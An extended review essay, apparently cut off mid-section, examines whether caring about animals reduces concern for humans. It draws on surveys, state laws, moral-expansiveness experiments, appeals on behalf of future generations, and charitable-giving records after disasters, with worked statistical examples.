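The sociologist David Nibert found in 1994 that people who supported animal rights tended to hold progressive views on race, women's rights and homosexuality. But he surveyed a single county in Ohio and did not adjust for political ideology. Park and Valentino adjusted for it in *Animals Are People Too* (2019), using data from the General Social Survey, which has drawn on nationally representative samples of Americans since 1972.

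The survey included two questions about animals in 1993, 1994 and 2008. The first was whether animals should have the same moral rights as human beings, and about 30 percent of respondents agreed. The second was whether scientists should be allowed to cause pain and injury to animals such as dogs and chimpanzees if it produced new information about human health. Park and Valentino compared the answers with six attitudes to people, in separate analyses that each included between 877 and 2,260 respondents. They adjusted for political ideology, religiosity, income, education, age, gender, race and work in animal industries.

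| Attitude to people | Link with equal moral rights for animals | Link with opposition to painful experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Government should help people with medical bills | Positive | Positive |
| Government should spend more on the poor | Positive | Positive |
| Same-sex relations are not wrong | Positive | Positive but uncertain |
| Government should help improve Black Americans' living standards | Positive | No clear link |
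| US-born children of undocumented immigrants should be citizens | Positive | Not available |
| Would vote for a qualified woman for president | No clear link | No clear link |

None of the eleven comparisons showed clear evidence of competition. Among the largest differences, people who strongly favored government help with medical bills were 55 percent more likely to support animal rights than people who strongly opposed it. The results were less consistent for the question about animal experiments, where only two of the five links were statistically significant at the usual level. That question is also the more demanding test, because people had to weigh harm to animals against benefits to sick humans.

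The adjustment for politics was incomplete, because people rated their own politics on a single scale from liberal to conservative, and two people who both choose "moderate" may disagree on many issues. Three of the six attitudes also concern government spending or assistance. Someone who trusts the government may want it to pay hospital bills and protect animals without being unusually sympathetic to people or animals. Trust in government is a weaker explanation for the answers about same-sex relations, because that question does not mention the government.

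Park and Valentino then compared laws in the fifty states and Washington, DC. An animal charity, the Humane Society of the United States, had scored each state's animal protection laws in 2013 from 0 to 100. The lowest score was 13 and the highest was 73. States with strong protections for people also tended to protect animals, even after the researchers adjusted for income, religiosity, race, the size of animal agriculture and Barack Obama's share of the 2012 vote:

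- Moving from a state near the bottom on LGBT rights to one near the top predicted an animal protection score 13 points higher.
- The same move on hate crime laws predicted a score 14 points higher.
- States that let undocumented students pay the lower in-state college tuition scored 9 points higher.
- How much a family could earn and still qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, had no clear link with animal protection.

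States with more animal protection laws also have more laws protecting minorities. If animals competed with people for legislators' limited time, these states might have fewer. But some legislatures may pass more laws of every kind, in which case the two kinds of protection would appear together even if work on animal bills delayed bills that help people.

Park and Valentino suggest that the null result for Medicaid may arise because Americans blame poor people for being poor. But in their own national survey, people who wanted more spending on the poor were more likely to support animal rights. Another possible explanation is that extending Medicaid costs a state much more money than passing a hate crime law, and it may be easier to feel goodwill toward several groups at once than to fund help for all of them. With only 51 observations, this explanation remains a guess.

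### People who value nature above human outgroups

Averages can hide differences between individuals. In *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*, Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos (2021) looked for people who assign more moral worth to animals and ecosystems than to marginalized or stigmatized humans. They called these people tree-huggers and those with the opposite ranking human-lovers. In three studies with 985 participants, more than a third were tree-huggers.

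Tree-huggers were also more likely than human-lovers to attribute mental capacities to animals, and less likely to attribute them to outgroup members. This matches the pattern that critics of animal advocates describe. Someone who sees a rich inner life in wolves but very little in refugees is unlikely to treat refugees well.

The total moral worth that people assigned was the same in both groups. Rottman and colleagues had predicted this because people often treat moral concern as zero-sum. But the way the researchers divided the participants could by itself produce equal totals, so the result doesn't show that tree-huggers shifted concern from outgroups to nature.

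Let *N* be a person's rating of nature and *O* her rating of outgroups. She is a tree-hugger if *N* − *O* is above zero. Whether tree-huggers have higher totals depends on how the total is related to that difference:

Cov(*N* + *O*, *N* − *O*) = Var(*N*) − Var(*O*)

The terms for the relation between *N* and *O* cancel out. If ratings of nature and outgroups vary by the same amount, the total is unrelated to the difference, whether the two ratings compete, are independent or support each other. (A total that includes other beings will also be unrelated to the difference if those beings' ratings rise equally with *N* and *O*.)

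The size of the minority is almost as uninformative about competition. Suppose outgroups have an average rating of 5 and nature an average of 4, both ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and both follow a bell curve. The share of people who rate nature higher is then:

| Correlation between the two ratings | Share who rate nature above outgroups |
|---|---|
| −0.4 | 38% |
| 0 | 36% |
| +0.4 | 32% |
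| +0.8 | 21% |

A substantial minority therefore appears at every correlation in the table, including clearly positive ones. When the correlation is +0.4, tree-huggers rate nature at 5.2 and outgroups at 3.8 on average, while human-lovers rate nature at 3.4 and outgroups at 5.6. The two ratings add up to 9 in both groups. Tree-huggers care less about outgroups than human-lovers do, even though people in the whole population who care more about nature also tend to care more about outgroups.

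The label can also mislead in individual cases. A woman who rates forests at 8 and foreigners at 7 is classed as a tree-hugger, and a man who rates forests at 2 and foreigners at 3 is classed as a human-lover, even though she rates foreigners four points higher than he does.

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, looked for the same two groups beyond the United States. They analyzed 42 student samples (7,443 people) and 86 nationally representative samples (640,178 people) from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. At least 25 percent of participants valued nature above humans, and about 35 percent valued humans above nature. Differences between countries explained only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in the moral worth people assigned. People were more likely to put nature first in countries with higher human development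 and better environmental records.

People who put nature first had stronger pro-environmental attitudes and, to a lesser extent, more bias against outgroups. But Law and colleagues found no consistent evidence that valuing nature comes at the expense of valuing humans. Both findings can be true, because some people may put nature first out of a low opinion of outgroups and others out of an unusually high opinion of nature. Only the first group would add to a link with bias.

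People may also care about animals for different reasons. Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, found that vegetarians and vegans gave similar moral standing to animals people tend to like, such as rabbits, and animals people tend to dislike, such as rats. Omnivores distinguished between them more sharply. Unlike someone who protects only lovable animals, a person who protects rats on principle could apply the same principle to unpopular people. The researchers did not ask about people, so it is unknown whether this difference separates tree-huggers from others.

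### Support for animals among people who dislike humans

Misanthropy, or dislike of humanity in general, gives some people a reason to support animal rights. In *Misanthropy, idealism and attitudes towards animals*, Wuensch, Jenkins and Poteat (2002) describe how someone deciding whether an experiment on monkeys is justified may weigh the harm to the monkeys against the benefit to humans. The less she likes humans, the less that benefit matters to her, and the more likely she is to oppose the experiment, even if she cares no more about monkeys than the experimenter does.

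This reasoning applies only to people who weigh costs against benefits. Ethical idealists, as the researchers define them, tend to reject such weighing, so their opinion of humanity should have less effect on their views about animals. Wuensch and colleagues gave 154 college students five items on misanthropy, ten on ethical idealism, and 28 on animal rights and animal research. As they predicted, misanthropy was associated with support for animal rights among the students who were not idealists, but hardly at all among the idealists.

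One route to supporting animals begins with low regard for people. On this account, the low regard leads to the support, so a misanthrope who lost interest in monkeys would not become fonder of humans. Concern for animals could also lower regard for people, for example if a volunteer who films slaughterhouses for a year comes to think badly of humans, but a survey that questions students only once can't show whether this happens.

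Misanthropes also complicate the other surveys. Both the speciesism scale and the General Social Survey include questions about animal experiments, which a misanthrope may answer the same way as someone who cares about both people and animals. Misanthropes should therefore weaken any link between support for animals and sympathy for people. The links in these surveys were still positive, which suggests that misanthropes are a minority of those who support animals.

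### Humans first

Most people who care about animals still care about humans more. In *Liking but devaluing animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) call the tendency to value humans more than animals anthropocentric speciesism. *The Moral Standing of Animals* measured it by asking 140 Americans to divide 100 donation points between a charity that helped humans and one that helped animals. Each charity could spare one individual a day of pain and suffering for $10. On average, participants gave 68 points to the humans and 32 to the animals. The researchers then donated $100 of their own in proportion to the responses, so the choices had real effects but cost participants nothing.

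People with low speciesism scores gave animals more, as expected. After adjustment for empathy, beliefs about animal minds and several other measures, a person one standard deviation below the average on speciesism is predicted to give humans about 12 points fewer than someone with an average score, which still leaves 56 points for humans and 44 for animals. The predicted split is equal only at about one and a half standard deviations below the average, which is an unusually low score. Most participants were women, who tend to score lower on speciesism, so a balanced sample might have favored humans even more.

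Beliefs about intelligence don't fully explain this priority. The same participants gave 72 points to humans with severe mental disabilities and 28 to chimpanzees, although they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) also found that most people put humans first even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities.

People who feel closer to animals than to other people may still think that humans have a stronger right not to be sacrificed. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, by Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, reports ten studies with 4,662 participants on whether it is permissible to harm a few individuals to save more of the same kind. Participants were more willing to harm a few animals to save many animals than to harm a few humans to save many humans, even when they felt more socially connected to the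 animals than to the humans.

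## Experiments that raise concern for one group and measure the others

Randomized experiments most directly test whether coming to care more about nonhumans makes people care less about humans. They raise concern for one group and then measure concern for the others.

The method works only if the treatment raises concern for the first group and has no separate effect on the others. Suppose students watch a film about a pig farm that also shows workers losing fingers to machinery. If the students then care more about migrant workers, the reason may be that they saw workers injured, not that they came to care more about pigs. Experimenters can rarely avoid this problem completely, because many arguments for caring about one neglected group apply to others.

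### Editorials that liken animals to humans

*Exploring the roots of dehumanization* (Costello and Hodson, 2010) tested whether narrowing the perceived gap between humans and animals improves attitudes to immigrants in Canada. Participants read one of three kinds of editorial. The first presented animals as similar to humans, able to make choices and understand cause and effect. The second presented humans as similar to animals, with basic instincts such as hunger and lust influencing much of their behavior. The third emphasized the divide between humans and animals.

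People who read an editorial saying that animals are like humans "humanized" immigrants more than people who read the other editorials, and this held even for highly prejudiced people. Humanizing people here means crediting them with qualities considered uniquely human. *Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization* (Costello, 2012) gives the example of traits related to openness and conscientiousness, which Canadian participants attributed less to immigrants than to Canadians.

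Participants who humanized immigrants more also felt more empathy for them and were more likely to see immigrants and Canadians as one group. Both predicted friendlier attitudes. Random assignment supports a causal claim only for the first step, from the editorial to humanization, because the experimenters did not assign anyone to feel empathy.

Critics of such measures argue that people may deny an outgroup good human traits because they dislike it. *Dehumanization after all* replies that most studies balanced favorable and unfavorable traits or adjusted for the difference. The dispute matters less here. If concern for animals competed with concern for humans, the editorial about animals should worsen ratings of immigrants, whether those ratings reflect liking or perceived humanity.

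Participants probably did not guess what the researchers expected. When Costello asked laypeople what causes dehumanization, they strongly rejected the idea that believing in a gap between humans and animals was a likely cause, even though those who believed in a wider gap dehumanized people more. Someone who has just read about clever animals therefore has little reason to think the experimenter wants kind answers about immigrants.

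### The direction of the comparison

In *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012) had 36 Australian students write for ten minutes about how humans and animals are similar, then mark which of 26 animals they felt morally obliged to show concern for. Students who wrote about how animals resemble humans chose 20.4 animals on average, while those who wrote about how humans resemble animals chose 14.1. But the students chose which comparison to write about, and those already fond of animals may have preferred to write about how animals resemble humans.

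In the next experiment, the researchers assigned 52 students to read one of the two editorials about similarity. Those who read that animals are like humans chose 15.0 animals on average, and those who read that humans are like animals chose 10.1 (*d* = 0.71). The researchers excluded two students from the second group as outliers, who each chose more than 23 animals. Including them would raise that group's average to at least 11.2 and cut the difference from 4.9 animals to about 3.8 or less.

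The last experiment also measured concern for people. Canadian students wrote about what makes animals similar to humans, what makes humans similar to animals, or what makes telephones similar to computers. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would feel like intervening if others treated Black people, Asians, Muslims, Aboriginal people or immigrants unfairly. After excluding vegetarians and vegans, the researchers analyzed 109 students' answers to the questions about animals. For the question about outgroups, they also excluded students who belonged to any of those groups, which left 90.

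| Essay topic | Animals chosen | Speciesism (1 to 5) | Concern for outgroups (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How animals are similar to humans | 14.6 | 2.15 | 82.8 |
| How humans are similar to animals | 10.7 | 2.61 | 71.4 |
| How telephones are similar to computers | 10.9 | 2.54 | 77.0 |

Students who likened animals to humans reported more concern for outgroups than students who likened humans to animals (*d* = 0.66). Students who wrote about telephones are a better comparison group, because that topic should not change anyone's concern for animals. Students who likened animals to humans scored only 5.8 points higher than the telephone group, or about 0.36 standard deviations, and the difference was not statistically significant. With about 30 students per group, the result is compatible with anything from a small loss of concern for people to a gain of about 14 points.

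Students who had likened humans to animals scored lower than the telephone group, which accounted for about half the gap between the two animal-essay groups, but this difference was not significant either. If the drop is real, telling people that they are only animals might make them less willing to defend outgroups while doing nothing to help animals.

Bastian and colleagues explain the importance of direction with a model of similarity that Amos Tversky published in 1977. To judge how similar *A* is to *B*, a person counts the features they share and subtracts the features that only one of them has, giving more weight to those that only *A* has:

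Similarity of *A* to *B* = shared features − *p* × (features only *A* has) − *q* × (features only *B* has), where *p* is greater than *q*

People know more about humans than about other animals, so they can list more features that only humans have. Suppose a student thinks of 10 shared features, 20 that only humans have and 5 that only animals have, with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2. The similarity of animals to humans is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. The similarity of humans to animals is 10 − 16 − 1 = −7. So the two seem more similar when the comparison starts with animals.

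When it does, people mostly think of shared sensations such as pain and hunger. Bastian and colleagues suggest that this also reminds them that all humans have these sensations. If so, the essay could raise concern for immigrants even if concern for animals has no effect. Students who chose more animals did report more concern for outgroups, but kinder students would tend to do both even if neither caused the other.

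### Later tests with other outgroups

Costello's thesis on the same subject, *Re-huminization*, describes an experiment with four editorials and a neutral control. Prejudice toward both animals and immigrants was significantly lower when the editorial described animals as similar to humans. The design is so close to that of the 2010 experiment that it is safer not to count this one as an independent replication.

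A test with a different measure found no benefit for people. In *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*, Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024) described animals to adults and to children aged 5 to 12 as having feelings, intentions and beliefs. Both groups then saw animals as more similar to humans, but they were no less likely to dehumanize an outgroup blatantly, that is, to openly liken its members to animals. The researchers suggest that blatant and subtle dehumanization may need different remedies. The earlier benefit may also have been smaller than it seemed, or specific to the measure used.

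The closest test by other researchers is Budžak's (2025) Serbian dissertation, *Uticaj opažene sličnosti ljudi i životinja na međugrupne odnose* ("The influence of perceived similarity between humans and animals on intergroup relations"). In two experiments, with 214 and 265 participants, some people read about the similarity of humans and animals, and others read a neutral text. Those who read about the similarity scored lower on speciesism in both experiments. In the second, they also reported more empathy for ethnic minorities and dehumanized them less, but they wanted just as much social distance from them as the others did.

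The text did not increase empathy for animals in either experiment, so a gain in empathy for minorities is unlikely to have come from greater empathy for animals. It could have come from the drop in speciesism. Social distance did not change, which suggests that readers may feel more empathy for a minority without becoming more willing to live near its members.

None of these experiments found that a text likening animals to humans reduced concern for people. However, they all measured attitudes to outgroups, so they could have missed a drop in concern for family and friends. Experiments about future people have also measured concern for those closer groups.

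### An appeal on behalf of future people

In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) tried to raise concern for people who will be alive long after the participants have died. In their first study, they randomly assigned 1,582 American participants to one of two tasks or to no task.

In one task, participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path just before a child came along. They said whether they would pick up the pieces, then read that harm matters equally whether the child cuts herself in a week or in a century. In the other task, participants imagined leading a government committee responsible for future generations and wrote a short speech. Both groups also read that future lives are as valuable as present ones and that protecting them is a moral responsibility.

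Everyone then answered 28 questions about future generations and completed a version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale with 30 beings, including people living 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years from now. The scale again had no limit on the total.

Both tasks raised concern for future people, with effects of 0.24 for the committee task and 0.25 for the broken bottle task. Ratings of family and other ingroup members, and of nature, did not differ significantly between the three conditions. People who did the committee task also gave present-day outgroups higher ratings than people who did no task (1.93 vs. 1.79, *d* = 0.21).

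This is some evidence against competition, but the scale is poor at detecting small changes in concern for family. The researchers also chose the sample size to give a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, so the study could easily have missed a loss half that size. The questionnaire also included three items about technology and AI, but Law and colleagues report no test of them in the main text.

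### Who loses when the points are fixed

The second study gave 1,588 new participants the same tasks, but afterward they divided 100 points among the groups. This can show which groups participants take points from, but not whether concern is limited, because the total was fixed.

| Group | No task | Committee | Broken bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingroup (family, friends and acquaintances) | 65.9 | 61.4 | 62.8 |
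| Outgroups (strangers and people in need) | 10.7 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Nature (animals, plants and trees) | 14.6 | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| Remainder (future generations and nonliving things) | 8.8 | 11.2 | 10.7 |

The ingroup, which had started with about two-thirds of the points, lost 4.5 points in the committee condition and 3.1 in the broken-bottle condition. Both losses were statistically significant, although the second narrowly missed significance after adjustment for age, politics, religiosity and social status. Outgroups' points stayed about the same.

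Law and colleagues suggest that the appeals shifted participants' sense of obligation from family and friends, who seem secure, to people who seem more vulnerable. On this account, participants spared outgroups because those groups also seemed to need protection. A simpler explanation is that outgroups had few points to lose. If the 2.4 extra points in the last row had come from the other three groups in proportion to what they had, outgroups would have lost only about 0.3 points, too little for this study to detect.

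That explanation doesn't explain the result for nature, which gained points. The gains of 1.8 and 1.2 points weren't statistically significant in this study, but in each condition the gain was about 40 percent as large as the ingroup's loss.

A third study repeated the broken-bottle task with 5,605 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. People who did the task gave future generations 1.0 more points and their ingroup 1.9 fewer than people who did no task. They also gave nature 0.8 more points, this time a statistically significant difference, and gave outgroups about the same. These effects were all very small, at 0.11 standard deviations or less. The gain for future generations was significant in three of the five countries when the researchers analyzed each separately.

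The ingroup total also combines immediate family, extended family, closest friends and acquaintances, so the results in the table can't show whether participants took the points from their children or from acquaintances. "Future generations" includes people living less than 100 years from now, so a participant who moves points from her family to this category may be thinking of her grandchildren.

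The same appeals reduced concern for the ingroup when people had a fixed number of points to divide, but not detectably when they could give any ratings they liked. This is consistent with the losses coming from the limit on points rather than from people caring less about their families. But Law and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the formats, and the two questionnaires also listed different beings. A single experiment that randomly assigned both the appeal and the format would give a cleaner comparison.

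### People who did not finish

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if similar people finish the study in each group. In the first study, only 28 percent of the final participants were in the committee condition, compared with about 36 percent in each of the others. In the second, the share was 26 percent. Law and colleagues suspect that more people quit the committee condition because the speech was demanding.

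If equal numbers started each condition and everyone without a task finished, about 24 percent of the committee group dropped out of the first study and 31 percent out of the second. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more willing to please, which could make the speech seem to have effects it did not have.

It is possible to calculate how different the people who quit would have to be. Let *k* be the share who stayed, *S* their average score, and *C* the average in the group with no task. If the speech had no effect, the people who quit must have had an average score *Q* such that:

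*kS* + (1 − *k*)*Q* = *C*

For concern about outgroups in the first study, *k* is 0.76, *S* is 1.93 and *C* is 1.79, so *Q* is about 1.35. To explain the whole result, the quitters would have had to rate outgroups about 0.9 standard deviations lower than those who stayed did. For the ingroup's points in the second study, *Q* is about 76, which is about 0.6 standard deviations above the 61 among those who stayed. Differences that large seem unlikely, so quitting probably explains at most part of each result.

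The loss for the ingroup also appeared in the broken-bottle condition, where few extra people quit. The evidence for the gain for outgroups is weaker, because Law and colleagues report it only for the committee condition and found it in an exploratory analysis.

### Answers given a few minutes later

Participants in all these experiments answered questions soon after reading or writing something. That is too soon to detect a loss of concern for people that builds up slowly. A small gain in concern for outgroups could also fade within a day.

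Participants who had just read an appeal describing the protection of future people as a moral responsibility may also have rated future people highly out of politeness. Politeness is a weaker explanation for the higher ratings of outgroups, because the appeals didn't mention them. But when participants have a fixed number of points to divide, giving more to future people out of politeness means giving less to another group. The ingroup could therefore lose points even if participants' feelings about it hadn't changed.

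Law and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite earlier research in which the same tasks led people to give real money to causes that benefit the future. Those donations make politeness less likely to be the whole explanation. But they don't show whether the money would otherwise have gone to people alive now, which is the loss that matters for this claim.

The groups with no task create another uncertainty, because writing an essay takes effort, and writing about any good cause might put people in a generous mood. Bastian and colleagues' comparison essay about telephones controls for the effort but not the mood. A comparison essay about a human cause, such as a local food bank, would control for both.

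### From future people to animals

Like animals, future people can't vote, complain or return a favor, and many people place them near the edge of the moral circle. If raising concern for such a remote group left ratings of family unchanged, raising concern for animals might also leave them unchanged.

But future people are human, so caring about them doesn't require questioning whether humans come first. Participants may have thought of them as their descendants or as future citizens of their own country. Concern for pigs also conflicts with what most people eat, so persuading a father to care about pigs is more likely to start arguments with his family over dinner than persuading him to care about people in the year 3000.

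The argument in the broken-bottle task may extend to other groups better than the concern it produced. Participants read that harm is harm whenever it occurs. If "whenever it occurs" were changed to "whoever suffers it", the argument would cover both pigs and foreigners. It could then raise concern for both, or lead people to give their own relatives less priority. Someone who cares about pigs because she grew up with one hasn't learned such a principle, so her concern might have neither effect.

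An appeal on behalf of humans led people to give slightly more points to animals and plants, even though the total was fixed and every extra point had to come from another category. This is the closest these studies come to a result about nonhumans, but the spillover is from humans to nonhumans, and the opposite direction may work differently. In Sotis's model of public concern, the economy and the environment seemed to affect each other in opposite ways.

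### A design that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would first have to raise concern for animals and keep it raised. Researchers could randomly assign some people to several months of films, farm visits or contact with rescued animals, and others to equally engaging material about a human cause or a morally neutral subject such as architecture. Comparing the animal group with the human-cause group would show whether any change in concern for humans comes from caring about animals in particular or from taking up any new cause.

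The researchers should raise concern for nonhumans in more than one way. If people became kinder to immigrants after hearing an argument against drawing moral lines, but not after months with a rescued pig, the argument would be the more likely cause. If every method reduced concern for people, it would be much harder to attribute the drop to the content of a particular film.

These experiments would also have to measure what people do for those close to them and for strangers. Free ratings could record what participants feel, diaries could record how they spend their time, and bank records could show what they give. The size of a trade-off is clear when it is measured in money. Suppose the treatment raises the average gift to animals by $10 a year and lowers the average gift to people in need by $3. Then 30 cents of each extra dollar for animals came out of gifts to people, and the other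 70 cents came from savings or other spending.

To rule out a small loss, such a study would have to be large. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each for a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, on the usual two-tailed test, is roughly:

*n* = 21 ÷ *d*²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations takes about 525 people per group, close to the 530 that Law and colleagues planned for. Bastian and colleagues had about 30 per group for their question about outgroups, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.84 or larger. If a campaign raised concern for animals by 0.25 standard deviations and lowered concern for people by a third as much, detecting that drop of about 0.08 would take about 3,000 people per group.

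Finally, the researchers would need to follow up everyone they assigned, including people who stopped watching the films. People who lose interest in animals after a week may have the least time or sympathy to spare, so leaving them out would make it easier to find that concern for animals does not reduce concern for humans.

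## Records of donations, volunteering and public attention

Tax returns and charity accounts record how much money people gave away, whereas participants who divide 100 points on a questionnaire give up nothing. These records can show whether support for one cause takes resources from other causes, although most of the evidence concerns causes that help people.

A gift to a donkey sanctuary reduces a hospice's income only if the hospice would otherwise have received the money. Researchers estimate what donors would otherwise have done by comparing giving after an appeal or disaster with giving at other times.

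Donors who respond to an appeal may move money from other charities, or they may add to their total giving. They may also change the timing of their other gifts. Suppose a woman usually gives her regular charities £50 in spring and £50 in autumn. One spring she receives a new appeal:

| What she does | New appeal | Regular charities, spring | Regular charities, autumn | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
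| Ignores the appeal | £0 | £50 | £50 | £100 |
| Moves money to it | £20 | £30 | £50 | £100 |
| Adds a gift | £20 | £50 | £50 | £120 |
| Adds a gift and brings another forward | £20 | £60 | £40 | £120 |

In the last row, the appeal neither helped nor harmed the regular charities over the year, but a researcher who looked only at spring would think it had helped them, and one who looked only at autumn would think it had harmed them.

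### Giving after deadly tornadoes

In many laboratory experiments, a chance to give to one charity reduces gifts to others. But participants usually have a small sum to divide in a few minutes, which is unlike most giving. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, looked for the same effect in American tax records. They studied giving after tornadoes because their timing is unpredictable, so other changes in generosity are unlikely to coincide with them.

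They studied the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person in the United States between 2002 and 2017, and the charitable deductions claimed in about 27,000 ZIP codes. They focused on people who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path. These people had probably heard about the disaster, but their homes had not been damaged. The researchers compared each area's giving in years with and without deadly tornadoes, adjusting for income and local trends.

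Donations from these areas rose by $2.21 million for each death. Deaths are a proxy for the scale of the disaster, since each additional death came with about $18.5 million more in property damage. The standard error was $1.09 million, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about $70,000 to $4.3 million, so the evidence for an increase is moderate.

Donors gave more in total, so they did not only move money between charities. Some of the money for tornado victims could still have come at the expense of other causes, so Deryugina and Marx checked the receipts of charities in the donors' own areas. They estimated a slight increase, close to zero, but the interval around the estimate included losses almost as large, in percentage terms, as the rise in donations. An earlier version of the paper reported an interval that ruled out displacement of more than 16 percent. Neither version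 could show whether donors cut their gifts to charities in other states.

The tax data cover only people who itemize their deductions. These people make up about 30 percent of households but account for about 84 percent of individual donations, so the result is more representative of dollars given than of donors. Poorer households may have less room in their budgets for an additional gift. People also responded mainly to tornadoes in their own state, and being in the same state mattered more than distance. Additional giving may therefore be easier to find when it helps neighbors than when it helps animals such as hens.

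### Six disasters and 80,000 charities

Annual tax records can't show whether donors brought gifts forward by a few weeks. In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017) used daily records from 107,559 British donors with accounts for charitable giving. Between June 2009 and July 2014, these donors gave to more than 80,000 charities. During that time the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for thirteen large aid charities, launched six national appeals, including one for the Haiti earthquake and one for the war in Syria.

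The researchers compared giving in the 20 weeks after each appeal with giving at other times, allowing for the season, public holidays and the long-term trend. The table converts their estimates to percentage changes:

| Charities | First 5 weeks | Next 5 | Next 5 | Last 5 | All 20 weeks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee and its members | +381% | +54% | +12% | +4% | +71% (+61 to +82) |
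| All others | +11% | −6% | −4% | −3% | −1% (−4 to +3) |
| Health | +10% | −15% | −9% | −6% | −5% (−10 to −1) |
| Environment | +4% | −4% | 0% | +4% | +1% (−5 to +7) |

Gifts to other charities first rose, then fell below normal, so the total over the whole period hardly changed. The early rise came from donors who also gave to disaster relief. Donors who never gave to disaster relief barely increased their gifts to other charities, so extra advertising by those charities is unlikely to have caused the rise.

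Scharf and colleagues calculate that if all the extra money for disasters had come from other charities, donations to those charities would have fallen by 4.5 percent. The data rule out a loss that large, but the interval extends to about 4 percent, so considerable displacement remains possible. The better evidence against displacement is that total giving was about 7 percent higher over the 20 weeks.

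Health charities lost donations. However, the researchers examined six kinds of charity, and even if appeals affected none of them, there would be about a one in eight chance of a result this strong for at least one.

About half of these donors give enough to be in the top tenth of British donors. They can't withdraw money they have paid into their accounts, so a donor who didn't top up after a disaster gift had less left for other recipients. That should have made displacement more likely, but total giving rose.

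The version that Scharf and colleagues published in 2022 kept the main findings and an inference about "warm glow," economists' term for the satisfaction of having given. In their model, the early rise and later fall can occur only if warm glow from one charity can replace warm glow from another. The appeals increase giving enough to hide most of this substitution. If the model is right, a donor's capacity for warm glow can be limited even while their total donations rise.

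### Evidence that gifts do displace one another

Other records suggest more displacement. In *Does One Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?*, Reinstein (2009) used repeated surveys of the same American households between 2001 and 2005. Households that gave more to one kind of charity tended to give more to others. But when he examined changes within each household over time, many of the correlations were negative, particularly among larger donors. Household spending on holidays and restaurants can follow the same pattern.

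Higher income would increase gifts to several causes at once, so the negative correlations are striking. But they don't show which change came first, since a family may have left its church before it started giving to a wildlife charity.

In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found that gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent in the six weeks after foreign disasters, while political donations fell by 18.8 percent. These percentages apply to different totals, so they don't show how much of the new Red Cross money came from political giving. Some donors may also have given to their candidates after the six weeks, though late money may be worth less in an election campaign.

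The economists Laura Gee and Jonathan Meer reviewed this literature in 2019 and called the evidence "decidedly mixed," as Deryugina and Marx report. Asking donors directly doesn't settle the question, because few people like to admit that they gave less to other charities. Nearly 80 percent of American households that gave to disaster relief said this did not affect their other gifts.

Whether an appeal reduces giving to other causes may depend on how donors decide how much to give. A donor who responds to a sudden need, such as an earthquake, may spend less on herself. Someone who tithes, or who sets aside a fixed sum each January, can support a new cause only by giving less to an old one. People who plan their giving carefully could therefore divert more from existing causes than people who give on impulse, even if those who plan care more about everyone.

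### Donors to animal charities

The British records come closest to covering animal charities. The researchers sorted charities by an international classification whose environment group includes animal protection, according to the Hungarian statistical office KSH. The table shows no clear loss for that group after disaster appeals. But the group also includes charities for forests and rivers, so a gain for woodland could hide a loss for animal shelters. NCVO's *Classifying what voluntary organisations do* also explains that the English charity body that supplied the categories has expanded the standard list.

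More importantly, these appeals asked for help for people, so they test whether concern for humans reduces giving to animal causes, whereas critics of animal advocates claim the reverse. A comparable test of the critics' claim would measure whether donors give less to food banks after a sudden need among animals, such as an oil spill that kills thousands of seabirds.

Surveys of donors show that people who give to animal causes usually give to other causes too. *The People Who Support Animal Causes*, by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, found that only 9 percent of donors to animal causes had given exclusively to animals. About a third named an animal charity as the one most important to them. When asked to choose among animal charities, 79 percent named one for companion animals, so these donors are mostly supporters of dogs and cats rather than campaigners against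 factory farming.

In *Which Groups Are Least Likely To Support Animal Causes*, Faunalytics compared people of similar demographics who supported the same number of causes. Those who gave to animals were more likely than the others to give to veterans and disaster relief, and less likely to give to education and places of worship.

That adjustment would produce some negative links even if no gift had displaced another. If two people each support five causes and only one of them supports animals, the other must support one more cause of another kind. The positive links with veterans and disaster relief are harder to attribute to the method. They count against the stereotype that animal lovers have no interest in people, but they don't show how much animal donors would have given to veterans if they had not cared about animals.

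Volunteering has a stricter limit than giving, because people can draw on savings for an extra gift but can't save hours. As with money, a Saturday at a dog shelter takes help away from a soup kitchen only if the volunteer would otherwise have gone there. Tax records don't include volunteer work. Deryugina and Marx excluded the areas that tornadoes struck partly because people there may have given food, shelter and labor that their data could not measure. A study of volunteering would need diaries from the same people before and after they joined the shelter, covering their leisure time as well as their volunteering.

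### Whether one good deed excuses the next omission

Even an advocate with plenty of money and time might do less for people because she feels she has already done her share. Psychologists call this moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel free to behave less well afterward. For example, a man who has just signed a petition against battery cages might feel less guilty about walking past someone collecting money for the homeless. The opposite pattern is moral consistency, in which signing reminds him that he is someone who helps and so makes him more likely to give.

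Early summaries supported the existence of moral licensing. A 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies found a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) found that the effect was stronger in Western samples.

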